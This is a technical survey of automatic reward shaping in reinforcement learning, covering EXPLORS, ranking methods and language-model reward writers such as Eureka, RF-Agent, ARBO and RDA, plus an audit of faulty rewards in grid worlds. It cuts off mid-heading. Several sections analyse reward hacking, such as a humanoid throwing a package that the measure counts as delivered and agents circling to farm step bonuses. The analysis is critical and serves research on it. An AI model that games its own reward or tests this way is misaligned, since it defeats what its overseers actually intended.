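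Before the first success, G and V(s) are both zero on every run, so their difference is zero and the update does nothing. The learned reward therefore can't help the agent find the goal, and the agent has to rely on the bonus to reach it.

### Some updates in a five-square corridor

In a simple example, an agent starts on square 3 of a corridor of squares numbered 1 to 5. Stepping right from square 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while stepping left from square 1 ends it with no reward. The policy initially chooses left or right with equal probability. As in the experiments, γ is 0.99 and η is 0.01. For simplicity, the learned reward updates after every run.

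On the first three runs the agent walks left and off the end. All returns are zero, so the learned reward stays at zero everywhere. But after three visits the bonus for square 2 is now 0.5, while the bonus for square 4 is still 1, which gives the agent a reason to try going right.

On the fourth run, the agent walks straight to the goal. The sparse return from square 3 is 0.99², or 0.98, compared with an expected value of zero. The learned reward for going right from square 3 rises by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.5, or about 0.0025, and the learned reward for going left falls by the same amount. (The second 0.5 appears because raising one action's reward also raises the average it is compared with.) Squares 4 and 5 get nearly identical changes, so a single success slightly raises the learned reward for going right along the whole path.

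Failures become informative once the agent's expected return from square 3 is 0.5. A run that goes left and earns nothing then falls below that expectation, so the learned reward for left drops by another 0.00125.

These amounts are tiny compared with the bonus, which takes 99 visits to fall to 0.1. The agent mostly follows the bonus early on, then gradually shifts to the learned reward as successes add up and the bonus shrinks.

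### How much each part saves

Devidze and colleagues analyse a longer corridor, with 20 squares to the right of the start, 40 to the left and no time limit. They compare how many steps a simplified learner needs to find the best policy with neither signal, one, or both. They prove exponential lower bounds on this number for the two cases without a bonus.

Those two bounds are far too high. The proof adds up the chance of reaching the goal in 20 steps, in 22 steps and so on, but it counts only one path of each length. There are 20 paths with a single wrong step, and the number grows quickly with more wrong steps. The standard result for a random walk between two ends gives a 41 in 61 chance that a run ends at the goal and an average run length of 820 steps, so the first success takes about 1,220 steps. The last column below uses this result for the two cases without a bonus.

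| Signals added | Steps, by the theorem | Steps, with all paths counted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | at least 524,288 | about 11,700 |
| Bonus only | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| Learned reward only | at least 524,288 | about 1,220 |
| Both | at most 62 | at most 62 |

The combination still comes out ahead with the corrected numbers, which arguably make the reason clearer. With the bonus alone, the learner finds the goal quickly but has to work backwards from it one square at a time, which takes 20 successes. With the learned reward alone, one success is enough to mark the whole path, but the learner has to reach the goal by chance first. Each signal alone gives roughly a tenfold saving, and together they give a nearly 200-fold saving.

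The simplified learner also has an advantage over the real method because its learned reward is potential-based and computed directly from the first successful run, rather than built up through many small updates.

### Experiments with and without each part

The experiments used three kinds of environment. CHAIN is the same 61-square corridor, but runs last 40 steps and each action has a 5% chance of going the wrong way. The time limit makes it much harder than the theorem's version, since an agent moving at random reaches the goal in only about one run in 700. ROOM is a grid of four rooms with the goal in a far corner. In LINEK, an agent on a line must pick up the one correct key out of ten and carry it to the goal. The policy and the learned reward in LINEK are both neural networks.

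Each environment came in two versions. In one, the agent received a reward only for reaching the goal. In the other, it also received 0.01, a hundredth of the goal's reward, for reaching a "distractor" that was easier to get to. In CHAIN, the distractor was 15 squares to the left of the start, closer than the goal.

Devidze and colleagues averaged 20 training runs per method for CHAIN and ROOM and 30 for LINEK. They compared EXPLORS with the plain sparse reward, each of its two signals alone, and adaptations of LIRPG and SORS, a method that ranks the agent's own runs. EXPLORS did best in every environment, and in CHAIN it did so with two learning algorithms. The paper reports the results as learning curves, with no table of final scores.

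Removing the learned reward slowed learning. Removing the bonus did more damage when there was a distractor, because the agent could settle for the distractor's reward. In LINEK with distractors, the learned reward alone and both adapted earlier methods did worse than no shaping. This is probably because an agent that hasn't yet found the goal can only learn from runs that reached a distractor, and a dense reward fitted to those runs leads it back to the distractor. The bonus counteracts this because it stays above the distractor's reward of 0.01 until a state has been visited about 10,000 times.

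The comparisons between EXPLORS and its own parts are more trustworthy than those with LIRPG and SORS, because Devidze and colleagues altered both baselines. They approximated LIRPG without the original's gradient calculation, and they changed SORS to add its learned reward to the sparse one, whereas the original replaces the sparse reward with the learned one. All the environments are small, which they list as a limitation.

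The method also needs somewhat more human input than "self-supervised" suggests. For LINEK, the researchers chose to count visits by which of ten segments of the line the agent was in and which key it held. If the count had ignored the keys, walking to the goal with the correct key would have counted as no more novel than walking there without it.

### Ranking the agent's own runs

SORS, from *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021), instead learns a dense reward by comparing trajectories. The agent saves its trajectories, and the sparse reward determines which of any two is better. A network learns per-step rewards from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry penalty. The agent then trains on these rewards and produces new trajectories, and the cycle repeats.

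The justification is a theorem that two rewards have the same best policies if they put all possible trajectories in the same order. It holds only when actions have predictable results. Suppose three trajectories have true returns of 0, 1 and 10, and a learned reward scores them 0, 9 and 10, which preserves their order. If one action leads to the middle trajectory for certain and another leads to the best or the worst with equal chance, the gamble has the higher expected true return (5 against 1), but the safe choice has the higher expected learned score (9 against 5). Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions.

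They tested SORS on six simulated walking and swimming robots, with the usual reward withheld and given as a single total every 20 steps. Over five training runs per task, SORS learned faster than an agent trained directly on the delayed reward in all six tasks. In five of them, it also kept up with an agent that had the original dense reward. This is an easier test than a locked-room task because even a clumsy robot moves a little, so almost any two runs get different scores and can be ranked.

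Minoshima and Arai (2026), in *Autonomous Reward Shaping via Self-Generated Trajectories for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use the same cycle but add the learned reward to the environment's reward instead of replacing it. They also tested simulated robots with 20-step delays, where their method matched or beat the baselines' final performance on most tasks and learned faster. In a harder setting, with a single reward at the end of each run, it reliably reached high returns while the baselines tended to get stuck at low returns. Two of the baselines had novelty bonuses, so novelty alone wasn't enough in that setting. The abstract doesn't list SORS as a baseline, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from adding the reward rather than replacing it.

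Unlike EXPLORS, the ranking methods have no separate signal to help the agent reach its first success. They also discard the size of a return, so a run that earns 0.01 from a distractor ranks above a run that earns nothing, just as a run that reaches the goal does. This may be why Devidze and colleagues' version of SORS struggled with distractors.

### What the learned reward can get wrong

Both approaches assume the sparse reward is correct. If an EXPLORS agent trained on the CoastRunners score, the update would give credit to circling the lagoon, and a ranking would place the circling runs highest. The agent would then learn the wrong behaviour faster from the dense reward than from the original score.

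Lucky outcomes can also distort the learned reward, especially early on. In the corridor, suppose the agent chooses left on square 3, slips to the right and reaches the goal. The update raises the learned reward for going left by 0.0025, the same increase that choosing right would have earned. Later runs should correct this error, but until then they come from a policy trained on it. Devidze and colleagues limit the risk by updating the learned reward less often than the policy. In LINEK they also withheld the learned reward for the first 5,000 runs, because an untrained network produces spurious rewards.

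Neither learned reward has the potential-based form, so neither is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. EXPLORS is partly protected because its update uses only sparse returns, so an action that collects learned reward but hurts performance on the real task should lose credit. This protection fails if the agent drifts so far that it receives no sparse reward and its predicted return falls to zero. A cap on the learned reward also helps. In LINEK the cap is 0.1 per step, which limits the discounted total to about 4.5 over a 60-step run. This is tolerable because the goal there gives a reward of 1 repeatedly, but it would outweigh a goal that gave 1 only once.

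An agent can shape its own reward and still keep the guarantee. IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, describes a method called BSRS, in which the agent shapes its reward from what it has already learned, with proven convergence. Memarian and colleagues considered using their learned reward as a potential but decided against it, arguing that a potential's effect can wear off during training.

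Devidze and colleagues did not test their reward on another task or a new learner. Each agent built its own reward in a single training run, and the two learning algorithms in CHAIN did not share a reward. Minoshima and Arai's abstract reports no such test either. A finished EXPLORS reward might fail a relearning test because its update gives little weight to actions that the current policy rarely takes, though a new learner takes them often. The bonus also shrinks as visit counts grow, so it is almost zero by the end of training.

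## Eureka and its successors: reward code revised after each training run

An EXPLORS reward is a table or network of numbers, so it's hard to tell what behaviour it favours. A language model can instead write a dense reward as a short program, then revise it using records of the resulting training run. Most later work starts from the version in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), where the data come from the policies trained on each draft of the reward.

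### The Eureka loop

The language model receives a short task description, such as "to open the cabinet door". It also receives the part of the simulator's source code that lists what a reward can refer to, such as positions, angles and speeds. A person supplies a success measure, F, which scores a finished policy. For the cabinet task, F is 1 if the drawer has moved past a set position and 0 otherwise. The search then runs as follows:

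```
best = none
repeat 5 times:
    ask the language model for 16 reward programs
    for each program that runs:
        train a policy on it
        score the policy with F
        record F and every reward term during training
    winner = the program whose policy scored highest
    put winner's code and records in the next prompt
    if winner beats best: best = winner
return best
```

Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 and ran the search five times from scratch for each task, generating 400 candidate rewards in total. Language models often write code that crashes, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 programs ran. A single search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

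Each program has to report its terms separately, so that the records show how each one changed. According to advice in the prompt, the model should rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes, and rescale any term that is much larger than the others. When the researchers fed back only F, the average score fell by 28.6% across the nine tasks they tested.

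### A revision, before and after

The following revision is an illustration for the cabinet task, not output from Eureka. The first draft rewards a robot arm for bringing its hand near the handle and for moving the drawer:

```
reach = exp(-5 * hand_to_handle)
opening = drawer_position        # 0.4 when fully open
reward = reach + opening
```

Suppose training produces these records:

| | Start | Early | Late | End |
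|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| opening | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arm has learned to hold its hand at the handle, which earns 0.96 per step. Opening the drawer fully would raise this only to 1.36, and clumsy first pulls that move the hand away would lower it. The model might therefore rescale both terms:

```
reach = exp(-5 * hand_to_handle)
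opening = min(drawer_position / 0.4, 1)
reward = 0.2 * reach + 2 * opening
```

With its hand at the handle, the arm now receives a reward of 0.19 per step if the drawer is closed and 2.19 if it is open. Another policy has to be trained on this reward to find out whether this difference is enough.

Ma and colleagues give an example of a revision for a humanoid robot told to run fast. In the earlier version, the speed term was the exponential of forward speed, and it climbed to 235 while the posture term stayed near 3.3. The next version divided the speed by five before taking the exponential, which brings 235 down to about 3, and added a penalty for energy use. The robot's score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

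### How good are the rewards?

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks, nine with a variety of robots and 20 from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark for a pair of robot hands. They compared its rewards with the dense rewards that the benchmarks' designers wrote. Eureka matched or beat these on all nine of the first tasks and 15 of the 20 Bi-DexHands tasks. Ma and colleagues write in the abstract that Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks", but this figure seems to include ties, since the 24 tasks on which Eureka matched or beat the designers' rewards are 83% of the 29.

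To average tasks with different units, they used a normalised score:

score = (F with Eureka − F with sparse reward) / |F with human reward − F with sparse reward|

The human reward scores 1 by definition. Eureka's average score was 52% higher, after the researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3. They needed a limit because the formula can give very large values when the human reward performs only slightly better than the sparse reward. For example, one reward for the cabinet task scored 11.98 before the limit was applied.

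The benchmarks' designers had tuned the training settings to suit the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage in the comparison. But the reported result favours Eureka because it is the best of five searches, and each search had selected rewards using the same measure later used to grade them.

A single search may do much worse. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran a newer release of Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. The best of the ten rewards beat the simulator's original reward on four tasks, but the average reward did worse than the original on all five. A larger model would probably do better, but someone who runs only one search should still expect less than the headline results.

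Eureka can also start from a human-written reward. On every task where the researchers tried this, it gave better results than either Eureka or the human reward alone. On a task of pouring water from a kettle, one round of revision raised success from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

### Better searches for the same measure

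Eureka carries forward only the best program from each round, so a weak draft that one more revision would have fixed is lost. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every draft in a tree instead, in which each node holds a reward program and its training results and each child is a revision. They use the same family of search methods that ARMAP used to choose actions. To decide which draft to revise next, the search follows the child with the highest value of

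Q + λ (√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v)

Here Q is the draft's score, scaled to between 0 and 1 and adjusted for how well its revisions did. N counts visits. If a parent has nine visits, the square root is 2.15 for a child with one visit and 1.07 for a child with four, so the search is more likely to return to drafts it has visited less. The last term, v, is based on the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. The weight λ shrinks during the search, so the search shifts from trying new drafts to improving good ones.

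RF-Agent also varies its prompts to the model. A prompt may call for a new structure or new weights, a combination with another high-scoring draft, or a draft unlike any in the tree.

With GPT-4o and 80 candidate rewards per method, RF-Agent averaged a normalised score of 2.68 on seven tasks, against 2.00 for Eureka. About four-fifths of the difference comes from the cabinet task. Normalisation divides by the gap between the human and sparse rewards' scores, which is small on this task (0.11 against 0.04), so RF-Agent's raw score of 0.79 becomes 10.7 and Eureka's 0.52 becomes 6.9. Without the cabinet task, the averages are 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka.

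Gao and colleagues allowed each method 512 candidates on ten Bi-DexHands tasks. On the tasks where human rewards worked well, RF-Agent did about as well as they did, while Eureka reached less than half the human success rate on three of those tasks, including stacking blocks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent doesn't reduce the number of training runs.

The ranking reversed in a test with a smaller budget and a different language model. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) gave each method 128 candidates per task. Eureka averaged 79.2% success on ten Bi-DexHands tasks, and RF-Agent averaged 70.7%. Both teams were promoting their own methods, so neither comparison is neutral, but together they suggest that the value of tree search depends on the budget and the model.

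Li and colleagues argue that any fixed search rule wastes evidence. In logs of a tree search on seven tasks, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. In their method, ARBO, a coding agent runs the search from a folder that holds its notes and every earlier candidate's code, score, training curves and error messages. The agent looks through these with ordinary file and search commands, then writes the next batch of candidates. A separate program trains and scores them and keeps records the agent can't alter. The agent also gets a simple schedule for when to refine the best reward and when to start afresh.

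ARBO averaged 91.8% on the ten tasks, 30% above the mean of five earlier methods (the figure highlighted in the abstract) and 16% above Eureka, the best of them. After only 64 candidates, ARBO had passed the others' final scores, which saves substantial time when a single training run can take hours. The gain was largest where feedback was sparse. ARBO's final score was 2.9 times the baseline average on a simulated power grid, but 0.95 times on traffic signals, where delays give feedback at every step. ARBO also needs a capable agent, as a language model without reasoning gained almost nothing.

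### Removing the success measure

RF-Agent and ARBO still need F to be written by a person. Cardenoso and Caarls try to remove this requirement with LEARN-Opt, which also does not use the source code. A language model reads a text description of the robot and the task, decides how to measure success and writes code to do so. It does this three times, and LEARN-Opt selects the best candidate reward by a vote among the three resulting programs.

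The best of ten LEARN-Opt rewards beat the original reward on four of the five tasks. A simulated four-legged ant ran at 8.07 with the best LEARN-Opt reward, compared with 7.82 for the best Eureka reward and 7.04 for the original. But the average LEARN-Opt reward produced a speed of only 5.30. When the researchers put a human-written measure back into the loop, the average rose to 7.01.

The method still depends partly on people. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best of the ten rewards using their own measures, which a user without F would not have. The text descriptions were also based partly on the simulator's source code.

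Their results also suggest that the best score from a search can be partly luck. The best cabinet reward scored 0.82 with the random seed used in the search but averaged 0.52 with four other seeds. Li and colleagues report the best score reached during each search, so luck may have inflated some of the success rates in their comparison too.

GRACE, developed at Apple, takes expert trajectories instead of a success measure or a task description. Inferring a reward from expert behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it usually produces a neural network. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write a program that gives high rewards in states from the expert's runs and low rewards in others. At first, the others come from a random policy. The program's fitness is

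f(r) = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states

where D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π)

and π is the probability of the action taken. Suppose a state gets a reward of 2 and π is 0.5. D is then 0.94, which contributes −0.07 if the state comes from the expert and −2.76 if it doesn't. The language model sees examples that the program scores badly, along with its code, and revises it.

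Because the fitness depends only on stored states, testing a program doesn't require a training run. GRACE trains a policy only after a round of revisions, then adds the policy's trajectories to the non-expert examples. This can expose states that the reward overrates. But a policy that has learned the task well will also produce good states, and GRACE will treat those as non-expert examples too.

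On four simulated walking robots, policies trained on GRACE's rewards with GPT-4o earned 77% to 97% of the return earned by policies trained on the true reward. They beat GAIL, a standard method that uses an opaque network, on three of the four robots, even when GAIL had 200 expert trajectories. GRACE made about 2,000 language-model calls per task.

### Reaching the goal the wrong way

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) questions what a success measure selects for. In one of its tasks, a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while maintaining contact. A policy trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead. The benchmark counted the throw as a success because its measure checks only whether the goal was met.

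Eureka's records would not show the problem, because a throw and a push can produce similar numbers. The Reward Design Agent (RDA) therefore adds images. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks (seven for the package) and writes rewards with terms for them. After each policy has trained, GPT-5 examines images from several of its runs, scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains what went wrong. The reward whose policy has the highest average score goes into the next round. GPT-5 can then reword a subtask that was too vague, and it revises the code to address the failures it found.

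An intermediate policy in the package task leaned its torso against the box and pushed. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and found that the reward for forward motion had outweighed the reward for hand contact. The revised code multiplies the reward for forward motion by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's contact is 0.8 and the right hand's is 0, the average would be 0.4, but the smaller value is 0, so the policy gets no reward for forward motion.

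Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 16 tasks. Twelve were tabletop tasks for a robot arm from the ManiSkill benchmark, such as inserting a peg or plugging in a charger. The other four came from HumanoidBench and involved pushing objects, leaving through a door, delivering a package and shooting a basketball. To measure how well each policy's behavior matched the instruction, they recorded five videos of the policy and had GPT-4.1 rate each video four times on a five-point scale. They then averaged the ratings and rescaled them to between 0 and 1.

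| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the tabletop tasks, reaching the goal is nearly the same as following the instruction, and Eureka does nearly as well as RDA. The evidence that success hides bad behaviour comes mostly from the four humanoid tasks, where RDA's own policies fail more often than they succeed.

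On the package task, RDA reached full success within the first two rounds, when its alignment was only 0.30. Later rounds raised alignment to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Success alone would have given no reason to continue the search, because it was already at its maximum.

Most of the improvement over Eureka comes from analyzing the trajectories. On the package and charger tasks together, Eureka had an alignment of 0.31 and a success rate of 0.50. Starting each round from the previous best policy raised these to 0.35 and 0.55, and also analyzing the trajectories raised them to 0.82 and 0.83. Dividing the task into subtasks then raised the success rate to 1.0, with almost no change in alignment.

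A model rather than people assigned these alignment scores. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 come from the same developer and could make the same mistakes, in which case RDA's improvement would partly reflect the judge's errors. Even the best judge in Lù and colleagues' tests often accepted failures. The RDA researchers also wrote the humanoid instructions themselves because the benchmark has none, although Eureka received the same text.

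Another weakness is that the prompts have GPT-5 describe each subtask from the images and then classify its success using the reward values. Those values come from the reward being evaluated, so a badly written contact term could wrongly indicate firm contact and make GPT-5 more likely to approve it. The final ratings by GPT-4.1 don't have this problem, since that model receives only the video and the instruction.

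RDA also struggles when subtasks conflict. In the basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it.

### Where the specification problem goes

With Eureka, a person no longer has to write the dense reward but still has to write F, which is itself a proxy. Optimisation now happens at two levels, since each policy is trained to increase the output of a reward program and the search selects reward programs whose policies score well on F. A search through 400 candidates is a form of best-of-n, so it can settle on a reward program that F overrates. Better searches such as ARBO don't fix this, because if F counts a thrown package as a delivery, they may just be quicker to find a reward program that leads the policy to throw packages.

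In a 2023 experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic records with a person's everyday-language comments on how the humanoid ran. The resulting robot ran a bit slower than the one selected for speed, but a large majority of the 20 people who watched videos of both preferred it.

Moving the problem into F still helps. F doesn't have to guide learning, so it can be a single line that checks the result. A person can often write that line correctly when a good dense reward would take days. The gain is smaller for tasks where how the agent acts matters as much as the result, because F then has to describe the behavior too.

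The methods differ in what takes the place of a hand-written reward, and in what it costs to search:

| Method | What a person supplies | What selects the reward | Search cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | source code, task description, F | F | 80 candidates, repeated 5 times |
| RF-Agent | source code, task description, F | F | 80 or 512 candidates |
| ARBO | source code, task description, F | F | 72 or 128 candidates |
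| LEARN-Opt | descriptions of system and task | measures written by a language model | about 40 candidates, repeated 10 times |
| GRACE | expert trajectories | fit to expert and other states | about 2,000 model calls, few training runs |
| RDA | source code, instruction | ratings of trajectories | 20 or 40 candidates |

Each candidate normally requires a full training run, except in GRACE. Methods that drop F still need the task to be specified. GRACE's program may reward a habit of the expert that has nothing to do with the goal, while LEARN-Opt relies on a language model's interpretation of one sentence. RDA seems the most able to detect a bad method of reaching the goal, but only if the problem is visible and its judge recognises it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ARBO can't detect unnatural movement, because its records contain only text.

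### What reading the code can catch

A reward program has one advantage that a reward model such as ARMAP's lacks, which is that a person can read it. An example that Ma and colleagues print shows why this matters. The task is to turn an object in a robot hand, and GPT-4 has added what it describes as a penalty for large angular velocities. When the speed ω exceeds 5, the program subtracts

exp(−10 (ω − 5))

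At a speed of 5.01 the penalty subtracts 0.90, but at a speed of 6 it subtracts only 0.00005. This is backwards, because the penalty is large when the object spins slightly too fast and almost zero when it spins much too fast. The success score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so it gave no reason to reject the change. Testing two speeds in the formula is enough to find the mistake, and fixing it takes one line.

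The same mistake would be much harder to locate inside a neural network. A tester could discover that the network scores fast spins too highly, but would have to collect more training data to fix it because there would be no line of code to correct. With code, a tester can also check whether an added reward is potential-based and therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. Code also takes little compute to run, which matters when a simulator trains thousands of robots in parallel.

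However, a reviewer who reads only the reward code can misjudge it. The reward that led the humanoid to push with its torso included a term for hand contact, and a reviewer might well have approved it. But forward motion brought more reward than hand contact, which became clear only after a policy had trained. An odd-looking reward can also be a good one. Some of Eureka's rewards correlated negatively with the human-written ones and still produced better policies, including one for the robot hand that scored 1.45 times the human result. A reviewer therefore needs to see both the code and the behaviour it produces.

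Reward code also needs something to measure. A robot simulator provides the exact position of every hand and box, but no variable on a shopping site records whether a product's description satisfies a customer's request. The code could call a language model to judge this, but then the most important part of the reward would be as opaque as ARMAP's reward model.

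## An audit of machine-written rewards in grid worlds

Eureka and its successors discard most of the reward programs they generate, and their results give little information about why those programs failed. Wang and colleagues studied such failures by having a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write rewards for simple environments. They sorted the bad rewards by type and tested whether describing common failures to the model helps it fix them. Each reward took one to four calls to the model, whereas Eureka generates hundreds of candidates. This small scale left room for many controls, several of which weaken the main result.

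### Drafts, trial runs and results

Nine of the 13 environments are grid worlds from MiniGrid, the collection that includes DoorKey. The other four simulate robots, two that reach for a target and two that run or hop. Every agent trains with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. Most results are averages over ten random seeds, each with its own reward program.

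A reward program receives the agent's observation and action, the original reward, and some labelled facts, such as the agent's position, what it is carrying and a line of text about the latest event. The program also has a memory that lasts for one episode (a single attempt at the task), so it can give a bonus only once per episode.

In the one-shot condition, the model writes one program and an agent trains on it for 3,000 episodes. In the revised condition, an agent first trains on the draft in a trial run of 500 episodes. If the agent succeeds less than 95% of the time, the model receives its code, the success rate, the average reward and any automatic warnings, and writes a new version. After at most three trial runs, a new agent trains on the final program for 3,000 episodes.

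The table gives the percentage of successes in the last 100 episodes.

| Environment | No shaping | One-shot | Revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 64.3 | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

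Revising the rewards helped most in the larger DoorKey room and in KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a hidden key and fetch an object from behind a locked door. First drafts were much less reliable. They hurt performance in the small DoorKey room, which agents can solve without help, and made no difference in LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava.

In FourRooms, every added reward, including the hand-written one, did worse than no added reward. The task's only subgoal is finding the goal square, so there are no intermediate steps to reward, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the bonuses interfered with exploration. Results in two harder environments stayed below 1% regardless of the reward.

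The hand-written reward in the KeyCorridor row was poor, so the result doesn't show a machine beating an expert. Poor hand-written rewards are not unusual. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that people also tend to arrive at dense rewards by trial and error.

### Three kinds of bad reward

Wang and colleagues labelled 49 drafts that had gone through revision. They classified 23 as reward flooding, in which repeated bonuses outweigh the reward for the task, and 17 as misreadings of the environment's interface. Only one draft had bonuses too weak to matter, and the other eight fitted no single type. A second language model, labelling the same drafts independently, agreed on 35 of the 49. No second person labelled them, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the two main types are easy to recognise. Misreadings were more common in grid worlds,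 while flooding was more common in the robot tasks.

Many misreadings involved action numbers. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but the model sometimes treated the numbers as compass directions. For example, a program meant to reward moving right might check for action 1, which only turns the agent right. The agent could then collect the bonus by spinning on the spot.

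The model also invented fields that the environment doesn't provide. The programs printed in the paper substitute a blank when a field is missing, so a wrong name wouldn't cause a crash, but the agent would never receive the bonus. Human-written documentation contains similar errors. The Farama Foundation's reference page for KeyCorridor, *Key Corridor*, lists the action that opens doors as "unused", although the agent needs it to get through the locked door.

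### What 0.02 per step adds up to

The clearest case of flooding comes from DoorKey-8×8, where one program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes.

A bonus of 0.02 looks harmless beside a goal reward of about 1, but the agent can go on collecting it until the episode ends. According to the reference page for the task, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, failure earns 0 and success earns

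1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

*Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) reports a limit of 640 steps in the standard eight-by-eight room, and *StructRL* (2026) reports 360 for the six-by-six room. Both limits are ten times the number of squares. A direct route in the larger room takes 18 actions and earns a reward of 0.97.

The table compares that route with three ways of collecting the step bonus, assuming that Wang and colleagues kept the standard limit and that 12 of the 18 actions are steps forward. The last column applies their discount factor of 0.99.

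| Behaviour | Forward actions | Total reward | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 12 | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| Circle, turning after every step | 320 | 6.40 | 1.00 |
| Circle, turning after every third step | 480 | 9.60 | 1.51 |
| Push against a wall | 640 | 12.80 | 2.00 |

(The last row assumes that the program checks only which action the agent chose, and not whether it moved.)

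Without discounting, even the tightest circle yields five times as much reward as finishing. With discounting, the two yield nearly the same reward, but a wider circle still yields much more.

Reaching the goal compares even less favorably with circling for an agent early in training, which doesn't know the direct route. An agent that is beside the goal after 200 actions gets 0.74 for stepping onto it, including the bonus. If it goes back to circling, the remaining bonuses are worth about 0.99, so it does better by staying off the goal. A potential-based bonus would subtract the reward from circling as the agent returned to where it started.

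Novelty bonuses can keep an agent from completing its task in the same way. Wang and colleagues also tested random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching observations that a second network predicts badly. At a weight of 0.1, this bonus cut success in the small DoorKey room from 99.8% to 13.2%, but at 0.01 the agent succeeded every time. None of the weights they tried worked in the larger room, and adding the bonus to the one-shot programs there lowered success from 58.3% to 0.1%.

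### One program before and after revision

The model wrote flooding rewards despite the instruction in its first prompt to give each bonus only once. One draft for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step the agent held the key while the door was shut. It also subtracted 0.02 per step in the last fifth of an episode.

An agent that picked up this key on its fifth action and then stood still would collect 4.00 by the time limit, while one that finished on action 18 would earn only 1.47. With discounting, finishing earns slightly more than standing still, 1.29 against 1.14. The agent in the trial run succeeded 29% of the time.

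Later drafts reached 67% and 78% in their trial runs, and the agent trained on the final version reached 99%. Wang and colleagues credit part of the improvement to new code that tracks how far across the room the agent has got. But in the final program as printed, that code only stores the furthest position and never adds anything to the reward. The remaining terms are 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for the door, and a small penalty for staying on one square for more than 60 steps. So the repair was mostly deleting the two per-step terms from the first draft.

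### Which part of revision helps

Revision gives the model more attempts than a first draft does, allows the agent up to 1,500 more episodes, and adds a description of what tends to go wrong to the prompt. Wang and colleagues ran versions that separate the effects of these three changes.

| Condition | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| One-shot, trained for 4,500 episodes | 57.9 | 54.8 |
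| Best of three independent drafts | 92.3 | 60.1 |
| Revision with numbers only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Revision with numbers and a fixed list of failures | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Full revision, with automatic warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |

Extra training did not improve results for one-shot rewards in DoorKey, but it accounts for more than 40% of the apparent gain from revision in KeyCorridor. Asking for a better program while providing only the success rate and average reward also helped little, and in KeyCorridor it led to lower results than the first drafts.

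The fixed list has the same three entries for every program: don't give a bonus at every step, don't confuse action numbers with directions, and don't make bonuses too small. Adding it closed 19 points of the 29-point gap between numbers-only and full revision in DoorKey, and 59 of the 75 in KeyCorridor.

That leaves 10 and 16 points for the automatic warnings, which make the method "diagnostic-driven". Neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero with ten seeds. In DoorKey, a single seed explains almost all of the gap, since one agent reached 1% with the fixed list and 100% with the warnings, which alone moves a ten-seed average by 9.9 points. Wang and colleagues accept that the warnings may add little, and describe the list as a major active ingredient. Anyone generating rewards this way should start by writing down the known mistakes, which takes little effort.

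Full revision did not clearly outperform picking the best of three drafts with the same number of episodes. Picking the best draft came within about five points of revision in DoorKey and matched it exactly in UnlockPickup. Even the 27-point difference in KeyCorridor could be due to chance.

The 86.7% result for KeyCorridor is unstable. Wang and colleagues reran the unmodified method as the baseline for four other tests, with three to five seeds each, and got 71%, 53%, 55% and 40%. The samples are small and the spread is very large, but all four results are well below 86.7%, and three are no better than a one-shot reward with extra training. The DoorKey result is much more stable, with reruns of 93% or more in the corresponding tests.

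### Warnings that misfire

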